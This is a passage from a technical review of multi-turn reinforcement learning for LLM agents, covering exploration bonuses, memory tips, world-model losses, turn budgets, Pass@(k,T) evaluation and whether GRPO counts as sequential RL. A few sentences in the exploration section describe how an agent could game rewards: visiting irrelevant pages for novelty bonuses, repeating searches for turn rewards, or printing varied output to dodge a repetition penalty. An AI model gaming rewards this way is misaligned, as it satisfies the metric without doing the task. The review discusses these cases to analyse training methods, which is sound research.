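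*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the entropy bonus as the main safeguard against a policy that always makes the same choice. The bonus works only if more varied tokens lead to more varied actions. But an agent can keep its entropy high by rewording its reasoning, as in the template collapse that *RAGEN-2* described, and still open the same fridge every time.

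A *novelty bonus* instead rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the trainer stores the states seen so far and gives a reward of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of stored states similar to the current one. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists random network distillation among the alternatives. In this method, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network. Its errors are largest on inputs unlike those it has trained on, so the trainer can use the error as the bonus.

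Both versions depend on the assumption that new situations tend to be useful. This is plausible in a small game, but the web has an almost endless supply of new pages that are irrelevant to the task. An agent could collect the bonus by visiting them, much as it could collect turn rewards by repeating searches.

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this drift by penalizing repetition instead of rewarding novelty. The agent receives a fixed penalty whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one in the same episode. They designed this for agents in ALFWorld that repeat an invalid action until they run out of steps, or go back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. ALFWorld gives the same reply to every failed action, so every failure after the first in an episode is penalized, even if the agent tried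 a different action. They report higher success rates and fewer invalid and repeated actions on ALFWorld and WebShop.

The penalty relies on observations with fixed wording that the agent can't influence. Neither condition holds in a terminal. A coding agent that edits a file, reruns the tests and sees the same failures has learned that the edit didn't work, but the penalty would still apply. An agent could also avoid the penalty by printing a different number every turn. Dupty and colleagues acknowledge that free-form observations would need a looser measure of similarity.

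The evidence on search agents is discouraging but incomplete. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) added a bonus of 0.1 when a rollout retrieved a set of pages that no other rollout in the batch had retrieved. Training with the bonus produced a smaller gain than training on the task reward alone, but a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps. The untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, so there was little variety to add.

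### Carrying notes between attempts

A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching a new situation but doesn't show it what to try next. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a ScienceWorld task in which the agent must turn on a red light bulb. The bulb isn't in the starting room, but the agent tries to focus on it anyway, fails, and does the same in later episodes. The agent can learn from the reward that the attempt failed, but not that it should look in other rooms.

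Their method, EMPO², adds written tips to GRPO. After an episode, the policy writes a short tip about what happened, and the system stores it. In some later rollouts, the agent sees up to ten relevant tips. The trainer then either updates the policy with the tips still in the prompt, or removes them and trains the policy to take the successful actions without them. The second kind of update is meant to move the benefit of the tips into the weights. EMPO² also includes the 1/*n* novelty bonus.

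Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 19 ScienceWorld tasks, where scores range from −100 to 100, and tested it on new variants without any notes. The untrained model averaged −61.3, Reflexion 17.1, GRPO 33.2 and EMPO² 75.9. One of EMPO²'s largest improvements over GRPO was on a task about powering an electrical component, where GRPO scored 15.1 and EMPO² scored 94.3. EMPO² did slightly worse than GRPO at mixing paint to make a tertiary color. On WebShop, EMPO² succeeded 76.9% of the time and GRPO 66.1%. EMPO² beat the better version of GiGPO there by only 1.7 points, which is within the variation between runs.

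The method assumes that the model can work out why it failed. It also carries the same risk as training an agent to copy a better-informed model, as Su and colleagues did. If a tip gives the bulb's location and the trainer then deletes the tip, the agent learns to walk straight to that room without any way of knowing the bulb is there. A tip to search the other rooms is safer to learn from, because it also applies when the bulb is somewhere else.

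To keep training stable, EMPO² ignores tokens that would be very unlikely without the tip. This may also exclude some of the most novel behavior.

APEX also uses memory, but is designed to prevent the narrowing that occurred with Reflexion in the maze. A language model builds a map of milestones, such as "get the lantern", and records which ones depend on others. Every few episodes, the model reads summaries of recent play and adds options the agent noticed but never pursued. To choose the next milestone, the system draws a random score for each one, centered on its average reward so far. The scores vary less for milestones the agent has tried more often, so a rarely tried one still has a good chance of being picked. Untried milestones always come first.

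This gives the agent a list to cover in an environment that doesn't supply one. In the text game Deephome, APEX averaged 103.4 points over the last five of 50 episodes, compared with 56.8 for the next-best method. Without the step that adds untried options, its score in another game, Ztuu, fell from 29 to 5. Li and colleagues also tested APEX on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, with five attempts per task. Over the last three attempts, it succeeded on 68.2% of the Reddit tasks, compared with 53.8% for the best alternative, but on the map tasks it led an agent without memory by only 1.3 percentage points. APEX can only propose things that past episodes hint at. The agent's weights never change, so these results don't show that such a map would improve training.

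### Learning how the environment responds

An agent may also explore badly because it doesn't understand what its actions do. Chen and colleagues tested this with SPA, which teaches the agent to predict the environment before any reinforcement learning. The model first plays the game, and before each move it describes the current board and predicts the next one. The trainer replaces these descriptions and predictions with the true boards, fine-tunes the model on the corrected record, and then runs ordinary PPO. Chen and colleagues also added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the text.

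| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Sokoban, Pass@1 / Pass@8 | Frozen Lake, Pass@1 / Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% / 47.3% | 17.2% / 49.2% |
| PPO | 25.6% / 34.0% | 22.1% / 30.7% |
| PPO with coordinates | 52.7% / 53.9% | 27.6% / 34.8% |
| Prediction, then PPO with coordinates | 59.8% / 69.5% | 70.9% / 75.0% |

On Sokoban, most of the gain in Pass@1 came from the coordinates, which make the board easier to read, while on Frozen Lake most of it came from learning to predict. SPA's agents visited fewer different states than those trained with plain PPO (25 instead of 40 on Sokoban), but a much larger share of the states they visited were on a successful path.

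SPA needs the true state of the game. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own uncorrected descriptions instead, Pass@1 on Sokoban fell from 59.8% to 39.2%. The knowledge is also specific to the game, since training on Sokoban didn't help on Frozen Lake. Their one test outside the grid games and Sudoku was on ALFWorld, where SPA raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's Pass@1 from 30.4% to 52.1%.

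Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, instead teach prediction during reinforcement learning and use only what the agent observes. One extra loss trains the model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. Another trains it to work out which action led from one observation to the next. Both fade out over the *T* steps of training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_0 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{next observation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}\big)$$

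The extra weight falls to half its starting value midway through training and to about 15% three quarters of the way through. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO alone succeeded on 72.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 56.8% of WebShop tasks, and EnvRL raised these rates to 77.4% and 67.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less than 3 points on each, which is within the variation between runs. Fading the weights helped the smaller model, which reached only 62.8% on WebShop when they were held constant. Doubling the starting weight removed nearly all the benefit.

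These losses provide a signal even when every rollout fails, since a failed episode still shows what each action did. They take 1.6 seconds per update, compared with about 155 seconds for generating rollouts. But they only teach the agent about states it already visits. Wang and colleagues found that their agents finished successful episodes in fewer turns, but didn't test whether the agents tried more approaches. EnvRL therefore seems to help agents learn more from the same experience rather than seek out new experience. The gains also may not carry over to software work, given the mixed results, described earlier, of training terminal agents to predict their observations.

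### Raising the turn limit during training

A higher turn limit lets the agent try something, fail and try again, but it also lets a poor policy take more aimless actions. In AgentGym-RL's search environment, Xi and colleagues found that agents with a limit of 10 turns improved quickly and then collapsed, while agents with a limit of 5 were stable but stopped improving at a lower level.

The ScalingInter-RL method starts with a low limit on turns and raises it at set points in training. The agent first learns to finish easy tasks quickly, then gets the turns it needs for backtracking and harder tasks. This works only if some tasks are solvable within the first limit. If every task takes at least eight turns, a limit of five produces only groups of failures.

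The table compares 7-billion-parameter models.

| Environment | Untrained | Fixed limit | Growing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 42% | 89% | 91% |
| Search questions | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| WebArena | 9.8% | 22% | 26% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement in every row. The category scores imply that the WebArena test had only 50 tasks, so the growing limit leads there by two tasks. The search result is somewhat better evidence, with about 400 questions, but a 4-point difference could still be chance. The training curves are stronger evidence for the method than the final scores, because they show it avoiding both the collapse and the early ceiling.

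### Exploring before getting a task

All these methods mix exploration with work on a task, but Ye and colleagues separate the two. Their agent explores without a goal, summarizes what it has learned, and then receives the task along with the summary.

This doesn't help agents that explore badly. Untrained Qwen models did slightly worse with their own summaries than with none, and ten steps of exploration hurt performance even when the explorer was well trained. Summaries of exploration by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the success rate of an untrained Qwen3-4B by 8.6 points on average.

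Ye and colleagues therefore used GRPO to train agents to explore, with the share of checkpoints found as the reward. They ran five task rollouts for every exploration rollout. The table gives average success rates across the three games.

| Model | Training | Straight to the task | After exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
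| Qwen3-4B | Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The last column gives the agent up to 100 extra steps, so it isn't directly comparable to the column before it. But exploration training also raised success by 2.5 and 3.3 points when the agent went straight to the task. One reason may be that the agent got stuck less often. In failed episodes, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%, and the agent recovered from 20% of its errors instead of none.

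Rewarding an agent for coverage requires a list of what there is to find. Someone has to write that list in advance, which is feasible for a simulated kitchen but much harder for a company's software. The environment must also stay the same between exploration and the task, and be safe to experiment in, unlike a live database.

### From small games to web and software work

The arithmetic of failed groups applies to any task with a pass-or-fail reward. The evidence for narrowing is more limited, because the fall in Pass@8 was measured in models of up to 3 billion parameters on grids of at most 6 × 6 squares. The same study found the opposite in two environments that use ordinary language. Web pages and code are closer to what models read in pretraining, so exploration collapse may be milder on tasks that use them.

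Several of the remedies also depend on things that games provide but real systems usually don't, such as true states, lists of checkpoints and identical wording. Xi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning itself helps most in simulations with clear rules. Their method raised the score on ScienceWorld from 1.5 to 50.5, a far larger gain than it produced on websites or search.

The best evidence from real software comes from Hou and colleagues, whose method, SPLICE, uses a stronger model to get training data from groups in which every rollout fails. The stronger model, with 122 billion parameters, reads one failed rollout and picks a point where a different move might have helped. The trainer restores the environment to that point, and the stronger model writes three alternative continuations, each at most 30% as long as an average rollout. The agent then makes three attempts to finish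 the task from the end of each continuation. Even a good move doesn't help an agent that can't follow it up, so the trainer discards continuations that never lead to success. It trains the agent to imitate the rest, with more weight on those that led to success more often.

The table shows success on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and BrowseComp-Plus, averaged over three training runs.

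| Training | Qwen3-8B, software | Qwen3-8B, research | Qwen3.5-9B, software | Qwen3.5-9B, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 16.4% | 53.2% | 42.5% |
| GRPO | 15.9% | 20.2% | 58.4% | 46.2% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24.4% | 26.7% | 59.9% | 49.4% |
| SPLICE | 25.7% | 29.3% | 61.2% | 50.7% |

With SPLICE, the agent learned to solve 18.9% of the software tasks it had initially failed, compared with 8.1% with GRPO. Failed groups therefore hold back training on real software as well as in games. The weaker model gained 9 to 10 points over GRPO and the stronger one 3 to 5, which is expected if a better starting model leaves fewer groups without a success. Imitating the large model's complete solutions before GRPO gave most of the same gain, so much of the benefit comes from seeing successful behavior. Both approaches need a stronger model to learn from, so a developer training the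 strongest model in existence cannot use either.

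## Measuring what multi-turn training has changed

Training can raise an agent's success rate by making it more reliable on tasks it could already do, or by bringing new tasks within reach. The success rate on single attempts doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose one agent solves every task half the time, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both succeed on 50% of single attempts, but with eight attempts per task, the first agent solves 99.6% of the tasks at least once and the second still solves 50%.

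### Counting attempts and turns

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, separates these two cases but ignores how much the agent may do in each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, by Zhai, Shao and colleagues, adds the turn limit. *Pass@(k,T)* is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds when each may last at most *T* turns. If *n* recorded attempts with that limit include *c* successes, the estimate for a task is

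$$\text{Pass@}(k,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* all failed. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, the estimate is 3% for *k* = 1 and 24% for *k* = 8.

Raising *k* shows which tasks the agent can solve at all, while raising *T* shows what it gains from interaction that more attempts wouldn't provide. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. On such questions, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 3% within 64 attempts when it couldn't search, 67% with one search and 77% with five. Most of the questions evidently didn't require two searches. An agent that has found the director can sometimes guess the nationality.

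Zhai and colleagues prove that Pass@(k,T) can't fall as the limit *T* rises, assuming that an attempt that succeeds under a low limit would also succeed under a higher one. Their data contradict this assumption. On questions that compare two things, the untrained model's success rate on a single attempt fell from 32% with a limit of two searches to 19% with a limit of five. This may be because agents with searches left keep searching when they should answer.

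### Five problems gained and one lost

Zhai and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the untrained model, one trained with GRPO, and one trained to imitate demonstrations. Both kinds of training used the same 200 questions, half needing two independent searches and half needing two dependent ones, where the second query uses the result of the first. The test had 100 new questions of each kind, plus 100 mathematics problems to be solved without tools. Neither kind of training included such mathematics problems. In the table, a problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. Each attempt at a search question allowed up to five searches.

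| Test problems | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Imitation: gained / lost | Reinforcement learning: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 5 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 3 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks with dependent steps. In single-response mathematics, the untrained model often catches up when given enough attempts. *What Broke & Why* describes one run in which training raised Pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered Pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On the dependent searches, the trained agent was slightly behind on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but moved ahead from about four attempts. This is odd because the method directly optimizes single-attempt success, and it may mean that training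 accomplished little on these questions.

### How much the counts prove

If training made no difference, each problem whose result changed would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Six changes would then split five to one or more unevenly 22% of the time, so the gain over the untrained model is weak evidence that training helped. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

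The mathematics row is another reason for caution. After training to imitate search episodes, the model solved five mathematics problems it had previously failed and still solved all those it had solved before, although the demonstrations contained no mathematics. Changes of this size can evidently occur without the effect Zhai and colleagues describe. The result also depends on when training stopped. A version saved 150 steps before the end solved 78 of the dependent questions, only one more than the untrained model.

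Failing 64 times also doesn't show that an agent can't solve a problem. If its true success rate is 1%, it has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so a problem can be counted as gained or lost even if the model stays the same. Zhai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by simulating new attempts at the observed success rates. This leaves out some uncertainty, because it treats a problem with no recorded success as impossible and keeps the same 100 problems. The 95% intervals still overlap, at 2 to 8 problems gained and 1 to 5 lost.

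The comparison with imitation is statistically stronger. On dependent searches, the reinforcement-learning agent solved nine problems that the imitation agent missed, and missed one that the imitation agent solved. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 2%. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, since both methods used the same questions.

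However, the demonstrations weren't the model's own successes. Zhai and colleagues constructed one per question from the dataset's annotations, using the exact title of a relevant paragraph as each query. An agent may have no way of knowing that title, and copying a better-informed model has the same problem. Training on the demonstrations also made the agent's searches less varied. In 64 attempts at a dependent question, the imitation agent tried 15 different query sequences on average, compared with 40 for the untrained model and 46 after reinforcement learning. This loss of variety particularly hurts Pass@64. The experiment therefore shows a weakness of these 200 demonstrations, but not necessarily of imitation in general.

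Imitation had the opposite result in a larger project, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. A 72-billion-parameter model was first trained to imitate its own successful episodes, which raised its Pass@10 on SWE-bench Verified from 31.0% to 43.0%. Reinforcement learning with the same context length then raised it to 54.6%. Some of the first gain probably came from better formatting, because the untrained model often wrote commands that the system couldn't read. The second gain is harder to explain by formatting, and it shows that reinforcement learning can help an agent solve more long software tasks within ten attempts.

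### Where the searches went wrong

Zhai and colleagues also read the episodes for the five dependent questions that only the reinforcement-learning agent solved. The untrained model found the right first paragraph each time, but then repeated its question, took the wrong name from the paragraph, or wrote a second query that was too specific. The trained agent copied the right name into its next query. Five questions is a small sample, but the examples suggest the trained agent had become better at using the result of one step in the next.

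Zhai and colleagues' broader evidence that training mostly changed the agent's reasoning is less convincing. Under the untrained model, the trained agent's reasoning had a perplexity of 3.08 and its search queries had a perplexity of 2.07 (a perplexity of 3 means about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely tokens). But the imitation agent's text had almost the same gap, 3.93 against 2.73, so reasoning may be harder to predict than search queries however the agent was trained.

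### When turns are scarce

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, applies Pass@(k,T) to more kinds of task. Agents built on models with 4 or 8 billion parameters write programs and receive test results after each submission, navigate a version of Frozen Lake without random slips, call tools, or query databases. With the full turn budget, the trained agents scored higher than the untrained ones at up to 128 attempts.

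Zhu and colleagues then fixed the number of attempts at eight and cut the turn budget, which the prompt always stated. The table shows success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO.

| Task | Full budget in turns | Quarter of the budget | Half of the budget | Full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 10 | 42.8% → 31.5% | 51.6% → 54.5% | 56.8% → 66.5% |
| Frozen Lake | 70 | 34.0% → 31.9% | 49.5% → 58.8% | 58.5% → 78.0% |
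| Tool calls | 24 | 4.8% → 3.8% | 23.2% → 27.5% | 37.8% → 45.0% |
| Database queries | 10 | 29.8% → 27.0% | 34.9% → 40.5% | 40.8% → 49.4% |

With a quarter of the budget, the trained agent did worse on all four tasks, although the difference was large only for programs. With half of the budget, it did better on all four. Some Frozen Lake and tool-calling tasks are impossible in so few turns, but an agent can in principle write any of the programs correctly on its first submission.

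One simple explanation is the reward used in training. The agent always had ten submissions, and success on the tenth earned as much as success on the first, so the reward gave it no incentive to make its first draft as good as possible. It also never trained with a smaller budget.

### Choices before and after a mistake

To compare single decisions, Zhu and colleagues gave the untrained and trained 4-billion-parameter models the same histories, half taken from each model's episodes, and sampled 16 next actions from each model. On Frozen Lake, they scored each move by how well the agent would do if it played perfectly afterwards. For programs, they used the share of unit tests that the next submission passed.

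They then repeated the comparison after introducing an error. On Frozen Lake, they added a random move that took the agent further from the goal. For programs, a smaller model edited the code so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | Programs | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model chose better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States after an error where the trained model chose better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
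| Untrained model's final success after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's final success after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model thus made slightly worse choices in ordinary states and clearly better ones after an error. In ordinary states, it was behind early in episodes and caught up later. Zhu and colleagues also tracked a set of states from the untrained model's episodes during training on programs. The agent's overall reward rose by 0.33 while the quality of its next submission fell by 0.10. Using the untrained model's states may put the trained model at a disadvantage, but the comparison in the table doesn't have that problem.

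The score for programs omits part of an action's value, because a rough draft that fails most tests can still reveal what the tests require. A lower immediate score may therefore be reasonable if the draft provides that information. The Frozen Lake score does account for later moves, and it shows the same pattern.

Zhu and colleagues call the injected errors proxies, since agents may make different mistakes on their own. They also collected 191 histories that ended in a genuine tool-call error, about half from each model. The trained model corrected the error in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model, so the improvement in recovery doesn't seem to depend on the errors being artificial.

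### Likely actions in unlikely episodes

Zhu and colleagues next measured how likely the untrained model was to write the trained agent's episodes. In terminal tasks, the untrained model assigned the trained agent's actions an average negative log-probability of 12.2, compared with 10.3 for its own actions. Under the untrained model, a typical action of the trained agent was therefore about a seventh as likely as one of the untrained model's own. The two distributions overlapped substantially.

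For whole episodes, they added up the difference between the two models over all turns:

$$\sum_{t} \big[\log \pi_{\text{trained}}(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{untrained}}(y_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is everything the agent wrote in a turn, including its reasoning. The sum was about 228 for the trained agent's successful episodes and 26 for the untrained agent's. Between episodes of similar length, the gap was still 186. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training helps the agent combine plausible actions into long, successful episodes.

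That may be right, but the sum also counts every difference in wording. If each of 20,000 tokens is 1.1% more likely under the trained model, the sum is about 219. A large value doesn't mean the untrained model would fail to reach the same result with different wording. The Pass@k results are better evidence of whether it would.

### Training with many turn budgets

Zhu and colleagues propose *BudgetMix* to address the dependence on long budgets. For each group of rollouts, the trainer randomly chooses a budget from 10% to 100% of the full number of turns, in steps of 10%. The prompt includes the total and remaining turns. An agent that runs out of turns without succeeding gets zero reward, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

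With GRPO and a quarter of the turns, BudgetMix raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success on programs from 31.5% under ordinary training to 45.5%, above the untrained model's 42.8%. On Frozen Lake, success rose from 31.9% to 40.8%. Across both model sizes, all four tasks and three algorithms, BudgetMix led ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 1.3 with all of them. It also largely prevented the decline in the quality of single actions. Agents can apparently learn to make better early choices without losing much performance on long episodes.

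*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent test on simulated phone apps and a grid game. All the agents saw the budget in the prompt. Training with ordinary task rewards improved on the untrained models, but training with the better budget-based rewards produced more successes within the limit. With ten steps, three of the budget-trained agents made nearly two app calls per step, while the agent trained with ordinary rewards made about one.

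Lamb and colleagues' results suggest that BudgetMix may not be the best version of the idea. One method stopped each rollout at its budget, much as BudgetMix does. Another let the rollout continue but gave it no reward if it overran. Averaged over all budgets, the first trailed the best method for each budget by 7.6 points and the second by 3.3. They point out that letting a rollout finish makes its extra turns available for training, though this takes more computing time. They trained each method only once per setting.

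### Recovering from errors and connecting steps

The benefits of recovery are consistent with the results for small budgets. The example below assumes a task that has 20 steps and fails if any error goes uncorrected. It uses the two correction rates for tool calls and assumes the trained agent makes slightly more errors.

| Agent | Error rate per step | Errors it corrects | Success without spare turns | Success with enough turns |
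|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10% | 27% | 12% | 22% |
| Trained | 11% | 41% | 10% | 26% |

As in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the trained agent does worse when it has no time for corrections and better when it does. It can gain an advantage over a long episode without making better first attempts.

Small improvements in connecting steps can also compound. If a solution takes 30 steps and training makes each of them 10% more likely, the whole sequence is about 17 times as likely. An untrained agent that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts has a 6% chance of at least one success in 64, while the trained agent's chance is about two thirds. This would look like a new ability in a test with 64 attempts, even though the untrained model already gave every step a reasonable probability. Zhai and colleagues call the process *reweighting*. For someone who can make only a few attempts, the distinction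 may not matter much.

Together, the two studies suggest that multi-turn training mainly improves how agents use what has already happened in an episode, including their own mistakes. The evidence for recovery is stronger, because it comes from direct comparisons on three kinds of task. The evidence for connecting steps rests largely on a handful of search questions and on likelihoods that also reflect wording. (How this affects the classification of the training is the next section's subject.)

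Recovering from errors seems to matter for finishing tasks. In 727 agent episodes with errors, *When to Intervene?* (2026) found a completion rate of 60.0% when the agent recovered from every error and 20.6% when it recovered from none. Easier tasks probably account for part of the difference. Recovering from only some errors didn't help; the completion rate in those episodes was 18.0%.

Ordinary training also leaves room to improve error recovery. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) adds an explanation of the error to a failed episode and has the model try several ways to recover. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's recovery rate by 5.7 points. The paper argues that standard reinforcement learning doesn't explicitly teach recovery, because it reduces a failed episode to a low score. Recovery can still improve as a side effect of ordinary training, as Zhu and colleagues found.

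### Larger models and longer tasks

*KARL* (2026) tests whether training lets a model solve new problems, using GLM 4.5 Air, which has more than 100 billion parameters. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the best of two attempts scored higher on average than the best of 16 by the untrained model. *KARL* interprets this as the trained model solving problems that the untrained one can't. But higher success rates on problems the untrained model sometimes solves could also produce this result. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 3% to 22%, two attempts after training are about as likely to succeed as 16 before, at 39% each. The result shows a large improvement on a larger model, but not what the untrained model would solve with hundreds of attempts.

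The largest test is in software. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks built by their company, Surge AI. Its single-attempt success rate rose on all six outside benchmarks. On DeepSWE, where agents add features to existing software, the rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, where agents may work for up to ten hours, it solved 5 of the 20 tasks, up from 1.

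The trained model's median episode also got shorter, falling from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, a set of terminal tasks. Mehta and colleagues didn't impose tight turn limits, so their results don't directly test Zhu and colleagues' finding, but they do show that a model can get better at long tasks without using more turns.

In the episodes they read, all from tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained one solved, the trained model often checked its own work. One task required a decompressor, and the machine had no reference program, so the model first wrote a compressor to produce test data. This resembles the recovery in smaller models, except that the agent looks for mistakes before anything indicates that it has made one.

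Mehta and colleagues ran each benchmark only once, so they can't say how many of the newly solved tasks were beyond the untrained model's ability. It could probably have solved many of them. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and the model might have solved some of the tasks it narrowly failed on a second or third try.

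## Judging whether the training is sequential reinforcement learning

Multi-turn training seems to help agents recover from mistakes, but that doesn't show what kind of learning produced the improvement. DeepSeek designed GRPO for single responses. Even in that setting, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that under two common assumptions the problem is a contextual bandit and GRPO is a kind of supervised training on filtered samples. How far this argument applies to agents depends on whether both assumptions still hold in multi-turn training.

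### The argument for single responses

The first assumption is that the state consists only of the prompt and the tokens the model has written so far. Each token then leads to exactly one next state, and nothing outside the text changes. Samineni and colleagues therefore treat the complete response as one *arm*, the usual word for an option in a bandit problem, and the individual tokens as steps in assembling it.

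The second assumption is that the only reward comes at the end and the trainer spreads it evenly over all tokens. This leads to supervised training in four steps:

1. Drop the KL penalty, and assume that no probability ratio has reached the clipping limits.
2. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so move the advantage outside the sum over tokens.
3. If the checker gives only 0 or 1, all correct responses to a question share one positive advantage $A^+$ and all incorrect ones share one negative advantage $A^-$. Split the sum into these two groups.
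4. Take the gradient. With *G* fresh responses of $L_i$ tokens each, it is

$$\frac{1}{G}\Big[A^+ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid x, y_{i,<k}) \;+\; A^- \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{incorrect}} \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid x, y_{i,<k})\Big]$$

Supervised fine-tuning on a text also follows the gradient of its tokens' log-probabilities. The first half of the formula is therefore fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and the second half applies the opposite update to its incorrect ones.

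Samineni and colleagues tested a simplified version that gives correct and incorrect answers equal and opposite weights. They compared it with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy for two Qwen2.5 models.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5 billion | Countdown, 0.5 billion | GSM8K, 1.5 billion | Countdown, 1.5 billion |
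|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Correct answers only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Incorrect answers only | 55.3% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Correct and incorrect answers | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

The methods hardly differ on GSM8K. They also scored within 2 points of each other on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where PPO with a critic did no better than GRPO. But GSM8K may be too easy a test. The 7-billion-parameter model's developers had already trained it for mathematics, yet it started at 0.07%, so it was probably getting the answer format wrong. Much of its gain may have come from fixing that. On Countdown, the larger Qwen model scored 18 points lower when it learned only from correct answers, as models usually do in filtered supervised training. Adding the incorrect answers closed about two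 thirds of that gap.

### Why the filtered version is also a policy gradient

The resemblance can be read in the other direction. Let *p* be the model's probability of answering a question correctly. Suppose the trainer samples fresh answers and gives every correct one a weight $w_+$ and every incorrect one a weight $w_-$. Leaving aside the division by length, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = w_+ \nabla_\theta\, p + w_- \nabla_\theta (1-p) = (w_+ - w_-)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

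Training on correct answers only ($w_+ = 1$, $w_- = 0$) gives $\nabla_\theta\, p$, which is REINFORCE with a reward of 0 or 1. Equal and opposite weights give twice that. GRPO's weights give $\nabla_\theta\, p$ divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2.3 times $\nabla_\theta\, p$ when a quarter of the answers are correct. On any one question, all three push towards a higher success rate on average. They differ in how much each question counts and in how noisy the update is.

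Noise probably explains the zeros from training on incorrect answers only. An untrained model almost never solves a Countdown problem, so this method lowers the probability of nearly everything the model writes and has no correct answers to learn from.

Filtered training on fresh samples is a policy gradient method, so GRPO is still one even though it reduces to filtered training. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* likewise describes REINFORCE and GRPO as closely related, differing only in PPO's clipping.

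Samineni and colleagues also object that spreading credit evenly across tokens ignores the return still to come from each token. But with a single final reward and no discounting, that return is the final score, so the basic policy gradient gives every token equal credit, as it did every turn. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends this result by proving that a trainer who knows only the total reward can still estimate the gradient without bias, even if the response earned that reward bit by bit at unknown tokens.

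The bandit label predates this dispute. *ReMax*, an earlier paper on training from human feedback that He and colleagues quote, calls such tasks "close to single-stage optimization problems" and uses this to justify dropping the critic. A bandit problem is also a standard, if simple, case of reinforcement learning. The part of the criticism that survives is about where the improvement comes from. For single responses, Samineni and colleagues attribute it to sampling from the current policy and filtering by outcome, not to working out which step mattered. Their results on GSM8K fit this explanation well.

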